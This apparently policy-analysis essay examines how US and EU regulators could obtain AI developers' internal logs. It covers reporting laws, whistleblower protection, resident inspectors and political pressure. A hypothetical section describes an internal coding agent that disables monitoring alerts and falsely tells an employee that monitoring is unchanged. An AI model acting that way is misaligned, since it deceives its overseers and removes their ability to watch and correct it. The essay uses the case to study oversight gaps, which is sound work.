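The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand stored records, written answers and testimony from AI developers. Its civil investigative demands work much like subpoenas, and if a company resists, the agency has to ask a court to enforce them. They are a strong tool for examining a known incident or a company's public claims about its safety, but investigators still have to know roughly what to ask for. In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating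 Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

A state that sues a developer can also demand relevant logs as evidence, as the newspapers did in the ChatGPT case. California and the other states now suing OpenAI may therefore see more than they would have under SB 53, though probably much later.

The European Commission has the widest powers already in force. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request information from a provider, and it can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk across the EU. To do so, it can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

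These powers may not cover a model that no customer has used. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and its introductory text suggests also exempting purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer could argue that its unreleased coding agent is exempt on both grounds. The Commission could reply that the agent is essential to a product sold in Europe if it writes that product's code.

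Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could ask to see a verifier's unredacted report and its "supporting materials". Logs that the verifier relied on would presumably count, but the rest of the developer's logs would not. Officials could also order an extra assessment after an incident, so they could at least direct the verifier to the right records.

### An agent that harms nobody outside

Suppose that on 7 December 2026 an AI agent at a large Californian developer is working on the company's own code. Three monitoring alerts keep interrupting it, so it switches them off and tells an employee that monitoring is unchanged. Staff discover this the next day and restore the alerts. The agent has harmed nobody, and no one outside the company could have noticed.

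| Law or power | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer tell anyone? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | By 23 December |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Not yet; later, probably on the same condition | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An auditor could not ask about it before 2028 | No date |
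| EU AI Act and code | In force | Probably not, without serious harm or a serious breach | Within 5 days if it were a serious breach |
| FTC investigation | Under way | Only in answer to a demand that covers it | By the date in the demand |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if this counts as loss of control | By 11 December |

The RAISE entry is an inference from Kwon and Casper, who describe the two states' provisions on internal use as nearly identical.

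If the agent had openly told the employee that it had switched off the alerts, SB 53's deception category would not apply, and the developer would not have to report the incident to anyone outside the company. That may be reasonable when one agent discloses a mistake that staff can quickly reverse, but less so if 50 agents do the same thing in a month. SB 53 does not require a count of such cases, and the quarterly summary need not mention them unless the developer's own risk assessment does.

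Developers could fairly object to reporting every alert. OpenAI's first monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, many of them from staff tests, and an office that received every company's alerts would soon stop reading them. A better rule would require prompt reports of a few defined acts, such as disabling a monitor or falsifying a log, whether or not they caused harm. Developers could send monthly counts of other alerts.

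### Employees who tell officials

In the example, the employee might report the incident even if the company doesn't. SB 53 protects safety staff who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the problem. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

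If such an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection doesn't cover telling an outside evaluator or a journalist, so on its own it would not have helped Tomek Korbak if OpenAI had dismissed him for what he told METR. Amendments also removed contractors from its coverage. Engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, and the agent in the example may not have caused one.

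European law gives whistleblowers more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can even protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it works through the laws of member states, so it may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

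The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection, and New York's law has none. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, although the corporate fraud study found better evidence for rewards than for legal protection alone.

### Proposals that go further

Kwon and Casper describe three gaps in all the rules they reviewed. First, it is unclear which internal uses the rules cover. California and New York expect a developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. A model might go from a trial with ten engineers to doing much of the company's programming without clearly passing the threshold.

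Another gap is that internal models keep changing after an assessment. A developer might assess an agent in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools in February. By March the agent could be much more capable, even if no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. Europe's code requires reassessment after material changes, but there too the developer decides which changes are material.

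The last gap is that officials must know about a model before they can ask about it, the circular problem described in the first section. New York's register only partly solves this. A register listing a company's internal models and each one's permissions would go further, while revealing little about how the company built them.

To make the existing reports more useful, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposes one standard report that would satisfy California, New York and the European code (Maheshwari et al.). Developers would write one whenever they began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this was safe. Indicators of insider threats, such as the risk of an employee misusing the model, would go mainly to regulators, in confidence.

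The proposal would fix much of the timing problem, because each report would be tied to the model rather than to a calendar date. It would also let officials compare companies. But it would still be self-reporting, because the developer would write the report and choose the evidence.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relies on government testing instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, more than any other American proposal here would require. Yet Kwon and Casper note that the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a developer makes a model available outside the company. A company could use a dangerous model internally without triggering the ban.

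Resident inspectors would let governments see daily events that occasional requests miss. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Federal rules give these inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Amodei and Altman promised evaluators very similar access. The rules also bar the plant from warning its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to.

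In an AI version, two or three officials could work in a developer's offices, using a terminal that lets them search its logs but not copy them. They could pick runs at random, including runs the monitor had not flagged, and ask staff about them the same day. In the example, they might notice that the monitor had stopped reporting for a night. The main weakness of every power to request information is that officials have to predict which incidents to ask about, and these officials would not need to.

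The comparison has limits because a developer's agents may change every week, while a nuclear plant changes slowly. Nuclear inspectors know which readings are normal, but nobody has agreed what a normal agent log looks like. Inspectors can also grow too friendly with the people they see every day, so the nuclear regulator limits how long they stay at one plant. An AI regulator would have to do the same with far fewer qualified people.

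### Leaks and other uses of the logs

Developers could object that a government with access to their logs would become an attractive target for spies. In January 2024, for example, intruders got into an online system through which chemical plants sent their security plans to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA found no evidence of theft, but it warned the plants that the intruders might have taken information.

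The danger is greatest if officials collect several developers' logs in one place, so officials should read the logs on each developer's premises, as OpenAI's evaluators did. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers insist on this for annual audits, and lets them limit copying and note-taking. The EU's AI Act requires officials to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it.

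As with evaluators, these rules don't stop officials from taking what they remember to a competitor. But developers' own employees also change jobs, and they know much more.

Officials might also use logs for purposes unrelated to AI safety, which is a harder problem. They could find evidence in a log that an employee lacked a valid visa, or that the company had trained a model on pirated books. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Officials must consider trade secrets and security first, but the law doesn't limit what the recipients may do with the reports.

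A law could forbid such uses, but legal protections can weaken. American tax law has strict confidentiality rules, yet in 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities. A judge blocked the arrangement later that year. Engineers from abroad could reasonably wonder how long similar protections for their logs would last.

The best reply is to keep personal information out of officials' hands from the start. The labels and gatekeeper described in the previous section would let an inspector study the agent without learning who the employee was. If an official wanted the name for another investigation, a court could decide whether to release it. The company deserves less protection, because a regulator should be able to use a log as evidence that the company lied to the public about an agent.

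### Expertise and political pressure

Agents' logs are hard to interpret even for specialists, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Even with full access to the logs, such an office could miss important problems, and companies could then say that the government had looked and found nothing.

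Governments can acquire the skill, as the UK's AI Security Institute has, though its tests in July show that expert officials can make risky mistakes too. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on licensed private verifiers, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent. This is quicker than building a new agency, but the government would still need people who could judge the verifiers' reports.

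Political pressure is the objection with the most recent evidence. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Officials under such a president might be slow to look at a favoured company's logs, while a different president might search a critic's logs for something embarrassing.

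The FRONTIER Act would give most of the new powers to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary could suspend a model's internal use for an initial period of up to 45 days. The department's handling of another technology case is not reassuring. The New York Times reported that its agents spent months investigating a major customer of chipmaker Nvidia for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also includes the department's response that it followed proper procedure.

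No design removes this pressure, but a law can make it less effective by sending the same information to several authorities. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and verifiers' reports, and could sue over violations themselves. An administration that wanted to suppress a report would then need officials it doesn't control, some of them from the other party, to stay silent. Developers could challenge an emergency order in court, which protects them from a hostile administration.

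The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. Oversight would then have depended much more on a reluctant federal department. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would instead let stricter state laws survive, though she had not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, which would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

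Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto what they pass. For some time, the states may be the only American governments that require developers to report on internal AI use.
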